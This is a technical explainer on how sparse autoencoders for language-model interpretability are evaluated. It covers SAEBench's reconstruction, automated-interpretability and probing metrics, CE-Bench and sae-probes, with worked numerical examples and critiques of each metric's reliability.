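# Evaluation suites for sparse autoencoder features

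## What sparse autoencoders are and why they are hard to compare

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to see which concepts a language model represents while it processes a text. Since 2023 they have proposed many SAE designs, presenting most as improvements on earlier ones. An evaluation suite is a software package that runs the same tests on any of these designs. The main one is SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has eight evaluations. It uses many tests because nobody has a list of the concepts an SAE ought to find.

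### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is used throughout this literature, the vector has 2,304 entries. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

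A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Features are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

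The usual explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, as described in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024), a model whose activation has n numbers stores far more than n concepts, each as a fixed direction in the space of activations. More than n directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that SAEs could be worth having even if it is partly wrong, because a faithful and readable breakdown of an activation is useful in itself.

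A toy case with two neurons and three features shows why individual neurons are hard to interpret. The "French" feature points along the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and "legal text" points along the second, (0, 1). "Recipe" lies between them at (0.6, 0.8). A token with the "recipe" feature at strength 2 has the activation (1.2, 1.6), so both neurons are active even though neither represents "recipe" on its own.

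One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from a model's activations. For example, a researcher can collect texts labelled French or not French, record the model's activations on them, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label. Because probes need labels, they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. An SAE trains on unlabelled activations, so it can find concepts that nobody had listed.

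### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In the basic form that Karvonen and colleagues give, an SAE consists of two equations, and a third defines what training minimises:

```
h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)            (encoder)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D                  (decoder)
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

Here x is the activation, (1.2, 1.6) in the toy case. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix W_E, adds a list of biases b_E and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the SAE has three units, called latents, whose rows in W_E are the three directions above, and that b_E is (−1.7, −1.7, −0.05). Multiplying gives (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), adding the biases gives (−0.5, −0.1, 1.95), and applying ReLU gives h = (0, 0, 1.95). Each entry of h is the value of one latent, so only the recipe latent is active.

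The decoder turns h back into an activation. Each column of W_D is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and a bias b_D, which is zero here. This gives the reconstruction, x̂ = 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56).

The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a sparsity penalty, λ‖h‖₁. The squared distance is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025. The L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, 1.95, and the coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes this activity. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.195 and the total loss is 0.1975.

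Every comparison also involves width and L0. Width is the number of latents, which is three in the example and between about 4,000 and 65,000 in the SAEs trained for SAEBench. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. Ablation means setting chosen latents to zero to see what changes. In the example, setting the recipe latent to zero reduces the reconstruction to (0, 0), which removes everything the SAE had captured about recipes.

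In the toy example, if the recipe latent took its true value of 2, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be 0.2, slightly higher than before. Training on this loss therefore has the side effect of pushing values below their true size, a bias called shrinkage.

The other side effect, which matters more for evaluation, is that the penalty can favor one latent for a pair of features over a separate latent for each. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can also be reconstructed exactly as "French" at 1.2 plus "legal text" at 1.6, but the penalty is then 0.28, so the loss is lower for the single latent. Even if the text were a French contract and the model held "French" and "legal text" as separate features, one latent for the pair would still give a lower loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature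 composition. Their example is an SAE that learns "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

### The seven variants in SAEBench

Most later designs change how the SAE becomes sparse. L0 itself gives no usable gradient for training, which is why the basic design penalises L1 and suffers the shrinkage that comes with it. SAEBench compares these seven:

- ReLU is the basic design above, which the SAEBench team trains by a recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024.
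- TopK, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another.
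- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, with zero below it and the unchanged value above it, and estimates gradients so that training can penalise L0 directly.
- Gated, from the April 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, separates the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the decision.
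- P-anneal, from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, replaces the L1 norm with a penalty whose exponent p falls below 1 during training, which brings it closer to a plain count of active latents.
- Matryoshka, the design of Bussmann and colleagues in their 2025 paper, requires several nested subsets of the dictionary each to reconstruct the input, so that early latents tend to be general and later ones specific.

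### Why there was no common standard

Unlike in the toy case, where the true features are chosen in advance, nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can count how many an SAE has found. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues wrote in the release post *SAEBench* (2024), "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is." Researchers instead relied on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for the quality they care about. By default, they trained each design at several levels of sparsity, plotted how faithfully each SAE reconstructed the activations against its L0, and preferred the design with the better trade-off curve.

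Each new architecture came with its own version of this curve.

| Source and date | Design | Language models | Rivals | Measure of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, April 2024 | Gated | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | ReLU with 50% more latents | Share of the model's prediction loss recovered |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | TopK | GPT-2 small (layer 8), GPT-4 | ReLU, ProLU, Gated | Normalised squared error; rise in prediction loss |
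| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024 | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B (layers 9, 20 and 31) | Gated, TopK | Rise in prediction loss |
| Bussmann and colleagues, December 2024 | BatchTopK | GPT-2 small (layer 8), Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) | TopK, JumpReLU | Normalised squared error; rise in prediction loss |

No two rows in the table have the same set-up, and the table omits some of the differences. The JumpReLU team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens. The BatchTopK SAEs had 3,072 to 24,576 latents and were trained on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In the Gated paper, the older ReLU design had 50 percent more latents because Gated SAEs can take up to 50 percent more compute to train. That is a reasonable way to equalise compute, but it makes the baseline different from the ReLU SAEs plotted in other papers.

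These choices can change which autoencoder scores best. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, both in reconstructing activations and in preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK still reconstructed activations more accurately, but it preserved predictions better only at the sparsest setting, 16 active latents.

Sparsity is also hard to match. Designers set the L0 of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE directly, but they normally control a JumpReLU SAE's L0 through a penalty that takes repeated training runs to tune. Bussmann and colleagues criticized the JumpReLU paper for picking the SAEs nearest to a target L0, and so comparing some whose L0 differed significantly. This criticism applies to the paper's human ratings of latents, which used the SAEs closest to 20, 75 and 150 active latents. It applies less to the main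 fidelity results, which are curves over a range of L0.

The quality of a baseline depends on how carefully it was trained. The SAEBench team learned this from its own beta version, in which ReLU SAEs seemed to suffer less from feature absorption than newer designs did. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In a March 2025 update to the release post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that the finding reversed once they trained the ReLU SAEs with the newer recipe. They attributed the early result to a large share of dead latents, which never fire.

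Even in a perfectly matched comparison, which SAE is better depends on what it is for. Explaining a model requires latents with short, accurate descriptions. Detecting something, such as toxic text, requires one latent or a handful that fire on every instance and on little else. Editing requires that ablating a few latents remove one concept and leave the others alone. These aims can conflict within a single design. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of active latents in their TopK SAEs, simple explanations based on token patterns fitted the latents less well, but labelled concepts became easier to read from single latents. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's results into one number because the weights would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise.

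### What the trade-off curve cannot show

The curve may not be a reliable measure of an SAE's general quality either. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly but give no insight into the model. Gao and colleagues had made much the same argument in a footnote in June 2024.

When only one latent is active, the reconstruction (ignoring the bias) is a direction multiplied by a number. Any activation is also a direction multiplied by a number, its length. A dictionary with a latent for every possible direction can therefore reconstruct every activation exactly, using only one latent for each.

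With two neurons, a finite dictionary is enough. An SAE could have 360 latents spaced one degree apart around a circle and numbered by angle. Every activation would then lie within half a degree of a latent, so the squared error would be at most about 0.008 percent of the activation's squared length, with an L0 of 1. This SAE would look excellent on a trade-off curve. However, the recipe token activates latent 53, which means only "the activation points at about 53 degrees". Adding "French" at strength 1, to make it a recipe in French, moves the activation to (2.2, 1.6), which activates latent 36 instead. The SAE therefore gives the two tokens no latent in common, even though they share a feature.

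Nobody trains such an SAE on a real model, because covering the directions of a 2,304-dimensional space would take far too many latents, so the argument proves only that a good curve is not enough. But milder versions of the problem occur at ordinary widths. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. For example, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may replace a general punctuation latent. Each is easy to understand, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation, a concept the model may well use. The curve can still improve when this happens. Karvonen and colleagues treat it as a necessary but insufficient test, which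 seems right, because an SAE that reconstructs badly has missed part of the activation, whatever its latents mean.

### From single tests to a suite

Researchers had been building other tests since 2023, each for one purpose. That year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored written explanations of neurons by how well a language model could use them to predict the neurons' activity, and Gurnee and colleagues probed small sets of neurons for labelled concepts. The pace picked up in 2024. Huang and colleagues published RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city or a person can be changed without affecting others. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labels for one well-understood task in GPT-2 small. In June, Gao and colleagues applied probes to single SAE latents across 61 datasets. In August, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used models that play board games,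 where the board state provides known features, though their metrics do not carry over to language models. In September, Chanin and colleagues introduced a measure of feature absorption.

SAEBench combined several of these approaches in one codebase. The beta came out on 10 December 2024, with results for the team's own ReLU and TopK SAEs and for JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. According to the release post, the two sets were not directly comparable because they differed in training data and number of training tokens. Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 with all seven variants, trained under standardised settings, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. After publication, the suite gained sae-probes, a larger version of its probing test with 113 datasets.

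In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, called the suite the de facto standard. He audited six of its metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them.

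## Measures without labelled concepts: reconstruction, sparsity and written explanations

Some of SAEBench's measures need no labels. Measuring reconstruction and sparsity requires only the SAE, the language model and ordinary text. Automated interpretability adds a second language model, which describes latents in words and then tests the descriptions. Researchers can run all of these on any SAE without deciding beforehand which concepts it should have found.

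### Sparsity and explained variance

Karvonen and colleagues measure L0, the average number of active latents per token, over 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, about 4 million tokens.

The average L0 does not show how often each latent fires. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50, the same 50 latents might fire on every token while the rest never fire, or all the latents might fire equally often, each on about one token in 1,300. SAEBench therefore also records each latent's density, the share of tokens on which it fires. The densities of all the latents add up to L0. A latent with a density of zero is dead, which wastes capacity. Latents with very high densities are also a concern because they tend to be harder to interpret.

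Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives in the reconstructions:

```
explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance from x to x̂)
                         / (average squared distance from x to the mean activation)
```

If the average squared distance is 4 between activations and their mean, and 0.8 between activations and their reconstructions, explained variance is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 0.

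SAEBench breaks the error down further, using cosine similarity to compare the directions of the activation and its reconstruction, and the L2 ratio to compare their lengths. In the toy case, where the SAE rebuilt (1.2, 1.6) as (1.17, 1.56), the cosine similarity is 1, but the L2 ratio is 0.975 because shrinkage shortened the reconstruction.

These reconstruction scores mean little without L0. Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline that illustrates this, in which every component from principal component analysis (PCA) is treated as a latent. PCA is a standard method that re-expresses data along new axes, ordered by how much the data vary along each. Its 2,304 components reconstruct the original 2,304 numbers exactly, but nearly every component is active on every token, so L0 is about 2,304 and the representation is not sparse.

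### Loss recovered

Explained variance counts all errors of the same size equally, though they may differ in how much they affect the language model's output. Missing one percent of the variance could do more harm than missing a fifth, if later layers depend on the one percent and hardly use the fifth. To measure this effect, SAEBench replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts the next token.

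The measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Loss recovered places the SAE between two reference points:

```
loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)
```

Horig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and H0 is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A score of 1 means the reconstruction left the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it was no better than replacing the activation with zeros. Karvonen and colleagues estimate the score from 3,200 sequences.

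Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the loss with the SAE is 2.7 and the loss after ablation is 10. The score is then (2.7 − 10)/(2.5 − 10) = 7.3/7.5, or about 0.97.

With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) has dropped from 8.2 percent to 6.7 percent, or by almost a fifth. The score is still nearly perfect because zeroing a layer's entire activation is so destructive that an increase of 0.2 is small compared with the gap of 7.5. If a gentler way of removing the activation produced a loss of 5 instead of 10, the same SAE would score 0.92.

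Differences between SAEs shrink in the same way. A second SAE with a loss of 2.6 causes half the rise in loss that the first does, but its score of 0.99 is only about 0.01 higher. The TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers reported the rise in loss itself, which avoids this problem, although a rise of 0.2 may matter more in one model than in another.

Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A reconstruction might worsen the model's predictions on some tokens and happen to improve them on others, and the two effects would partly cancel. SAEBench can instead compute the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens before and after the substitution. Any change in the distribution then counts against the SAE, even if it improves a prediction.

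### How SAEBench scores written explanations

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, without harming the model's predictions, even if its latents mean nothing to a person. Automated interpretability tests whether someone could describe those latents. Karvonen and colleagues randomly sample 1,000 latents from each SAE, excluding dead ones, and record their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

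In the first phase, a language model writes the description. It receives the sequences that activate the latent most strongly, plus others sampled with probability proportional to the latent's activation, so that the examples include some weaker cases. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fired. For a latent that responds to French cities, the model might receive passages with Lyon and Marseille in brackets and write "names of cities in France".

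The second phase tests that description on 14 sequences without brackets, in shuffled order. Two are sequences on which the latent fires most strongly, two come from the activation-weighted draw, and ten are random. The judge uses the description to predict which of the 14 activate the latent. The judge's accuracy is the latent's score, and the SAE's score is the average over its latents.

Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements of this kind correlated with human ones. According to the documentation of the software package, *SAE Bench*, the test takes about nine minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card, though users need an account with OpenAI.

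### Reading the score against its floor

A judge with a useless description can score above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because most of the test sequences are random text and a typical latent fires on very little text. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right and scores 0.71.

This calculation assumes that every sequence counts equally. Karvonen and colleagues describe the score only as accuracy, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used SAEBench's test, gives it as an unweighted average of correct predictions. A balanced version would average the accuracy on activating and non-activating sequences, so any judge that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

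The table works out the unweighted score for several kinds of judge, still assuming that no random text activates the latent.

| Judge's answers | Activating texts found (of 4) | Random texts wrongly chosen (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 4 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Description too narrow | 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Description too broad | 4 | 2 | 0.86 |
| All correct | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

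Chanin ran the test at its default settings on four public SAEs. The average scores were 0.82 and 0.84 for two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 0.86 for one on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for one on GPT-2 small. In a reduced set-up with 200 latents instead of 1,000, the first Gemma SAE scored 0.79. The judge was therefore right on about 11 or 12 sequences out of 14, compared with about 10 if it had always answered "no". These scores cover only about a quarter to a half of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. An SAE with random weights scored 0.69 in the reduced set-up, which is close to the floor.

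The floor applies to all SAEs, so it does not by itself make comparisons between them unfair, but it does change what a score means. A judge could average 0.85 with descriptions that miss half of the activating texts, so that score does not mean that 85 percent of the latents have good descriptions.

The floor also depends on how often the latent fires. If it fires on two of the ten random sequences, always answering "no" scores only 8/14, or 0.57. Firing frequency also affects the score of a judge that can identify some activating texts. A judge that never raises a false alarm but finds only half of the activating texts scores 12/14, or 0.86, when there are four of them, and 11/14, or 0.79, when there are six. The descriptions are equally good in both cases, but the latent that fires more often gets the lower score.

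In the release post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEs with a low L0 do better on automated interpretability and worse on loss recovered. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and reconstruction, and it may well be one, because a latent that fires rarely may be easier to describe. But at a given width, a lower L0 means the average latent fires less often, so part of the improvement in interpretability scores could come from how the test calculates them.

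The random texts are also easy to reject. Suppose the description of the French-city latent were "names of cities". It would be wrong, because the latent does not fire on Tokyo or Chicago, but the judge would lose a point only if one of the ten random sequences mentioned such a city. A test with deliberately similar texts, such as passages about cities in other countries, would catch the mistake. Both ways of choosing the activating texts favour strong activations, so a description can score well even if it fits only the strongest cases and fails on the weak ones, which may be far more numerous.

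Because the test scores latents one at a time, it also doesn't show what is missing from the dictionary. Separate latents for commas, periods and question marks could each earn a perfect score in an SAE that has no latent for punctuation in general. And because the test leaves out dead latents, an SAE can score well even if most of its latents never fire.

### Telling architectures apart

Automated interpretability scores distinguish SAEs from simpler ways of decomposing an activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope SAEs scored clearly higher than individual neurons, PCA components and the raw entries of the residual stream. This supports the claim that SAE latents are easier to describe than neurons.

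It has been much less useful for choosing between SAE designs. Reviewing earlier work, Karvonen and colleagues report that researchers had struggled to find statistically significant differences between architectures with this kind of evaluation. They also cite Anthropic's interpretability team, which in August 2024 found most variants roughly equal, though better than the standard ReLU design.

In a harder comparison, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, and repeated the training three times for each. The differences between the four designs stood out from the differences between repeated runs on only seven of 34 metrics. Those seven included all four reconstruction metrics but not automated interpretability.

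One likely reason is that only 0.29 separates the floor from a perfect score, and good SAEs occupy a small part of that range. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. A change in architecture that improved the descriptions of a few hundred latents in a dictionary of 65,000 would hardly change an average over 1,000 latents from that dictionary.

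A more serious possibility is that the test rewards something other than knowledge of the model's concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

### CE-Bench: stories in place of a judge

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, object instead to the test's use of an outside language model as a judge. Such a judge can give different answers from run to run, may be biased and makes results hard to reproduce. Their benchmark replaces the judge with a fixed set of stories.

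The benchmark's subjects come from 117 million entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. These were filtered to about 16,000 well-known things, and a random 1,000 were checked by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of stories for each subject, 5,000 pairs in all. The stories in each pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or context. Running the benchmark does not require a language model, although making the data did.

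The benchmark passes both stories through the language model and the SAE and averages each latent's value over the tokens of each story. This gives two lists of averages, V1 and V2, from which Gulko and colleagues compute two scores:

- The contrastive score takes the absolute difference |V1 − V2| for each latent and, after rescaling, keeps the largest. It is high if some latent responds to what changed between the stories.
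- The independence score adds V1 and V2, subtracts the average of this sum over the whole dataset and again keeps the largest absolute value after rescaling. It is high if some latent responds to this subject in particular.

Both CE-Bench scores keep only the maximum over latents, so each depends on a single latent per pair of stories. SAEBench's test instead averages over 1,000 random latents. An SAE with a few excellent latents and thousands of meaningless ones could therefore do well on CE-Bench and badly on SAEBench, so it is unclear whether the two should agree.

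Gulko and colleagues measured how far the two benchmarks agree on 48 public SAEs. The simple sum of the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. They then subtracted a sparsity penalty, because they had noticed that SAEs with more active latents tended to be less interpretable, and searched for the weight that gave the best match. A weight of 0.25 raised the correlation to 0.71, which is the source of the "over 70%" in their abstract. With the penalty, the two benchmarks put 77 percent of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 70 percent without it and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

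This is reasonable evidence that CE-Bench can serve as a cheap substitute for SAEBench's judge when a researcher wants a rough ranking of a varied group of SAEs. It is weaker evidence than 0.71 suggests, for two reasons. First, Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty to maximise agreement on the same 48 SAEs on which they report it, and their other 45 SAEs had no public SAEBench scores to check it against. This matters less than the second reason, because tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. Second, the improvement came from sparsity, which SAEBench's score already tracks, and two benchmarks that both favour sparse SAEs will agree to some extent even if neither measures meaning. The obvious control is to check how well a ranking by L0 alone matches SAEBench, but this is not one of the three formulas they compared.

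SAEBench's scores are GPT-4o-mini's judgements of short descriptions, subject to the floor and easy negatives described above. Gulko and colleagues are therefore wrong to call them "ground truth", and a substitute that matched them perfectly would have the same faults. The comparison of architectures also leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, because there were no SAEBench scores for them. These SAEs behave unlike the others, so including them would have better tested whether the agreement holds.

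### Does a better interpretability score mean a more useful SAE?

A more direct check on the score is to test whether it predicts success at a task. Wang and colleagues chose steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the residual stream as the model generates text, to push the text towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, covering three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents. They used SAEBench to score the SAEs' interpretability.

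The steering scores came from AxBench, a separate benchmark. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues used 100 latents and ten everyday instructions, with five instructions for choosing how strongly to steer and five for measuring the result. If a latent represents cake and the instruction asks for advice about a job interview, a language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it brings in cake, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

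The 90 SAEs make 4,005 pairs. For each pair, Wang and colleagues checked whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Tau was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs.

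The association is real but weak, and it depends heavily on sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active latents, tau was 0.54. It was −0.22 at about 520 and −0.05 at about 820, though neither differs reliably from zero. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity and averaged over the six levels, tau fell to 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both measures. The 0.17 figure is the relevant one for anyone choosing an architecture at a fixed level of sparsity. But noise in either score pulls tau towards zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than measured.

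Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are poor tools for steering, even when they are easy to describe. They therefore amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed in either direction, and selected the latents with the largest changes. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 percent over the best earlier selection method. The correlation with interpretability then disappeared, and in some cases turned negative. This second analysis ranks SAEs by how much they gained from selection, and SAEs that steered badly at first had more to gain, so it is not a straightforward repeat of the first.

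Still, one would expect a weak relationship given how the two tests work. The description of a latent comes from texts that activate it, and the judge checks the description against more such texts. The interpretability test never changes the latent to see how the model responds. A latent could fire reliably on mentions of cake but have almost no influence on the next word, so it would earn a high interpretability score and be useless for steering.

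## Tests with labelled concepts: sparse probing and feature absorption

Sparse probing and feature absorption start from a concept that people have already labelled, such as the language of a text or the first letter of a word, and look for the latents that represent it. Automated interpretability instead starts from a latent and looks for a description. Karvonen and colleagues describe both tests with labelled concepts as diagnostic, since people can identify a word's first letter without an SAE.

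### How sparse probing works

Suppose the concept is French text. The test has five steps:

1. Run the language model on texts labelled French or not French, and encode the activation of every token with the SAE.
2. Average each latent's value over the tokens of each text, which leaves one number per latent per text.
3. For each latent, compare its average over the French texts with its average over the others, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
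4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from those k numbers.
5. Measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen.

Suppose latent A averages 0.9 on French texts and 0.1 on the rest, latent B averages 3.0 and 2.6, and latent C averages 0 and 0.2. The differences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so with k = 1 the test selects latent A, which has the largest difference. A logistic regression on a single number classifies texts by a cut-off, perhaps at 0.5. If 95 of 100 French texts are above the cut-off and 97 of 100 other texts are below it, the accuracy is 0.96.

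Because step 3 compares raw differences, it can pick the wrong latent. A latent that averaged 12 on French texts and 10 on the others would beat latent A, even if its values varied too much between texts for any cut-off to separate the two groups. Karvonen and colleagues kept the rule because Gurnee and colleagues had found, when probing neurons, that it did about as well as more complicated ones.

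The probe also sets its own cut-off. Chanin points out in his audit that a latent firing weakly on all text and strongly on French can therefore score as well as one that fires only on French. The French-only latent would be far more useful to someone reading a list of active latents. None of the five steps uses the SAE's decoder.

### SAEBench's probing tasks

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five sources. They cover the profession of the person described in a short biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub code, and the topic of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters of each code sample, which they call a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. Without that step, a latent for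 licence wording could be mistaken for a latent for a programming language. Similar cues may remain in the other sources.

Averaging over tokens works well for properties that run through a whole text, such as its language. It works less well for properties that show up in only a few tokens, because a latent whose activation is 6.4 on one token of 128 and zero on the rest averages only 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues also tried taking each latent's maximum over the text, but averaging gave slightly higher accuracy.

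The test uses k = 1, 2 and 5, with a focus on k = 1 because a concept that maps to a single latent is easiest for a person to use. A low score at k = 1 and a much higher one at k = 5 suggest that the SAE has spread the concept over several latents.

For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues apply the same procedure to the raw entries of the residual stream instead of latents. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the single best entry gives an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE they trained does significantly better. So SAEs concentrate labelled concepts into fewer units than the model's own coordinates do. But scores are so similar across architectures, widths and sparsities that the test is little help in choosing an SAE. Gao and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, calling their probing metric "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets.

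### A larger version: sae-probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) introduced the later test, sae-probes. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks to find out whether probes on SAE latents could beat ordinary probes, and found that overall they could not. Some of the tasks are much harder than recognising French, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

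sae-probes has 113 tasks, about three times the 35 in the original test. Chanin counts this larger set as one of two main design changes, but he compares 113 with 5, which is the number of sources the original tasks came from. The number of sources still matters, because several tasks drawn from the same collection of biographies are likely to share its quirks.

The other change is in how the probe is trained. Its logistic regression has an L1 penalty on the weights, like the one SAE training puts on latents, to discourage it from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. Too strong a penalty keeps the probe from using real evidence, and the right strength differs between tasks. sae-probes therefore chooses the strength by cross-validation, which means trying several, checking each on held-back training examples, and keeping the best. This makes the result depend less on the tester's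 choice of settings.

Kantamneni and colleagues also read the latents at the last token of each text instead of averaging. They score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which requires no cut-off. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.1, the positive ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. SAEBench's version reports both AUC and accuracy. For benchmarking, the *sae-probes* documentation recommends its "normal" setting rather than the settings with scarce or unbalanced data.

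Chanin ran both tests five times on each of four public SAEs. The table gives the average accuracies.

| SAE | Original, k = 1 | Original, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.785 |

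On the original test, the wider Gemma SAE scores 0.034 lower than the narrower one at k = 1, which would fit the idea that wide SAEs split concepts across latents. On sae-probes the two are level. The tests differ in their tasks, their probes and the tokens they use, so the table doesn't show which difference removed the gap, but a conclusion about width can depend on the choice of probing test. Going from one latent to five adds between 0.09 and 0.13 on the original tasks, compared with about 0.04 on sae-probes.

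Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric in his audit. When he compared four Matryoshka designs, seven metrics could distinguish them, including sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 but not the original sparse probing test.

### How a latent loses part of its concept

A latent can have high probing accuracy and still have a systematic fault. For example, a latent that fires on 95 percent of words starting with S and on no other words would score 0.975 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative words. Someone relying on that score would not learn that the latent always misses certain words. The same kind of gap would be serious in a latent meant to detect bias or deception.

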